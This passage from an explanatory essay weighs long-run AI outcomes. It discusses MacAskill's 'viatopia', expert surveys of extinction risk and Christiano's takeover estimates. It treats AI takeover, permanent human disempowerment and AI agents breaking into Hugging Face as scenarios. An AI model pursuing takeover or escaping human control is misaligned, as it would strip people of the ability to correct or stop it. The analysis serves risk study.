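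An average value of 10% can also combine very different futures. Suppose 80% of surviving futures are worth 20% of the maximum, and the other 20% contain so much suffering that they are worth −30%. The average is still 10%. With an 80% chance of survival, replacing the terrible futures with ones of no value would add 0.8 × 0.06 = 0.048, more than twice the 0.02 gained by making survival certain. MacAskill takes s-risks seriously and thinks they could be the top priority on some moral views, though his essays are mostly about making good futures better.

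### Does a contested future keep more options open?

On MacAskill's scale, a future in which humans and AIs trade successfully under law and an ordinary utopia may both fall far short of the best future. If so, the more important difference between them would be whether people can still improve them. MacAskill's goal is "viatopia", a state from which society can guide itself towards the best futures without deciding in advance what they are. He suggests that it would combine a very low risk of catastrophe with many moral views, many open possibilities and thoughtful decisions.

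If humans and several AI powers in a contested future can all block one another, none of them can impose its values forever. But every year of conflict also brings some risk of catastrophe. Suppose a contested future has a 2% chance per century of ending in catastrophe and a 3% chance of turning into one of the best futures. Its chance of eventually ending well is 3/(2 + 3), or 60%. That is better than a settled future worth 30% of the maximum, if one ignores the value of the centuries in between. If the chance of turning into one of the best futures is only 0.5% per century, the chance of eventually ending well falls to 20%, and the settled future is better.

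Conflict can also limit future choices without a catastrophe. In an armed truce, a government that spent ten years debating what future it wanted instead of improving its defences might lose the power to choose. AIs might also commit early to demands they could never withdraw, as in DiGiovanni's bargaining model.

A settlement can keep options open, depending on its terms. A treaty that gave each side certain star systems forever would fix much of the future at once, while one that allocated them for a century at a time, with a court to handle disputes, would let later generations change the arrangement. Of the six scenarios, trade under law is closest to this second kind of settlement, but it could become harder to revise if people's incomes kept falling until only AI systems could afford to use the courts.

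### How researchers divide their probability

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a project led by the researcher Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. It asks them to estimate the probability of different long-run effects on humanity once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The table gives the 2016 medians from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) and the answers of 2,704 researchers in *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

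| Effect on humanity | Median, 2016 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | 10% | 23% |
| On balance good | 25% | 25% | 29% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 20% | 21% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 5% | 5% | 9% |

The means add up to 100%, but the medians do not, because each median is the middle answer for a single outcome. Few respondents were confident either way. AI Impacts found that 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

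For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts wrote to 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 replies (15%). Researchers also answered one of three more direct questions about extinction. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends this design as a way to check whether the wording matters, and reports that the median answer to each question was 5% or 10%.

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (AI Impacts, September 2026) reports a newer survey, from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. The general question was how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. Across all versions of the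 question, 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

Because the survey question combines extinction with permanent powerlessness, these figures are a poor guide to how likely mixed outcomes are. A researcher who puts extinction at 2% and comfortable but permanent powerlessness at 16% gives the same answer, 18%, as one who reverses the two numbers. The survey results don't show that these researchers disagree about how likely humanity is to survive.

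People who reply may also differ from those who don't. If the 90% who didn't respond to the 2024 survey would have answered 5% on average, the true mean for everyone invited would be about 6%, but they might equally have given higher answers. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the relevant venues. The results were also more than 18 months old when they came out, and agents had broken into Hugging Face in the meantime.

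*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that wording has large effects on surveys of this kind. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead about automating every occupation, the date moved to 2098. Since two similar questions about dates produced answers 56 years apart, a single figure for the fate of humanity should be treated as a rough estimate.

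The harms that worried most respondents were less severe than extinction. Portfolio reports that 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. This fits a mixed future, although people can worry more about a likely harm than about a worse but less likely one.

### Takeover, death and lasting loss

Individual estimates are easier to interpret if they separate the ways AI could go wrong. In 2023, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. He gave a 20% chance that most people would die within ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, with 11 percentage points from takeover and 9 from other causes, such as more destructive wars. He gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within the same ten years. This included a 15% chance of doing so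 without a takeover or most people dying, for example by creating a permanent dystopia.

More than half of Christiano's 46% therefore covers futures in which most people are still alive after the first decade. He warned that these were rough guesses that changed from day to day, and he has since become more pessimistic. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

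Most recent public estimates cover only extinction. Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance above 10% within a decade. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Hinton told the BBC that 10% within a decade did not seem unreasonable, but that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews in which Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance at 10% or more and Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about half.

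The interviewers found these people through their own contacts, and members of safety teams were overrepresented. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* mentions an earlier forecasting tournament that put the probability of extinction from AI this century near 3%. These experts know a great deal about AI, but none has seen a comparable event, so their estimates are based on personal judgment rather than observed frequencies.

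### What the other 90% contains

A 10% chance of extinction leaves a 90% chance that some people survive, but survival includes outcomes as bad as permanent AI rule. In 2023, Christiano estimated an 80% chance that most people would survive the first decade after powerful AI is built. His estimates imply that humanity would have irreversibly damaged its future in 26 of those 80 percentage points, or about a third. The remaining 54 also include some bad outcomes, such as a bitter but reversible struggle with AI.

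The probability that survey respondents give to middling outcomes is a poor forecast of coexistence with conflict. In the 2023 survey, respondents gave an average of 68% to the three answers between extremely good and extremely bad. A researcher with no idea what will happen might put 20% on each of the five answers, which gives the middle three 60%. Those numbers would reflect her ignorance, and she might well think that AI will end in either utopia or extinction once it is strong enough.

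"More or less neutral" could also describe very different worlds. AI might matter little, or its large benefits and harms might offset each other, as when it cures cancer but starts three wars. IDM describes a similar ambiguity in a study by MIT researchers, in which 272 experts rated 24 risks. The experts spread their probabilities over moderate and catastrophic harm, which indicated doubt about how severe the harm would be. The study also counted any loss above $100 billion as catastrophic, and losses from Hurricane Katrina exceeded that amount in 2005.

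Polls that allow only one answer lose even more information. Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, and PlayTech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 48.5% expected a good long-run effect from AI and 9.7% an extremely negative one. A researcher who gave extinction a 30% chance and a good future a 70% chance could reasonably have chosen "good".

Survey designers could ask about mixed outcomes directly by having researchers suppose that people and powerful AI both exist in 2200. The researchers could then estimate the chance that a human court can order a large data centre to shut down and that engineers can carry out the order. They could also estimate how many people had died in conflicts with AI during the previous fifty years. These estimates would still be guesses, but readers could use them to tell an armed truce from life under AI rule,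 which they cannot do with an answer like "on balance bad".
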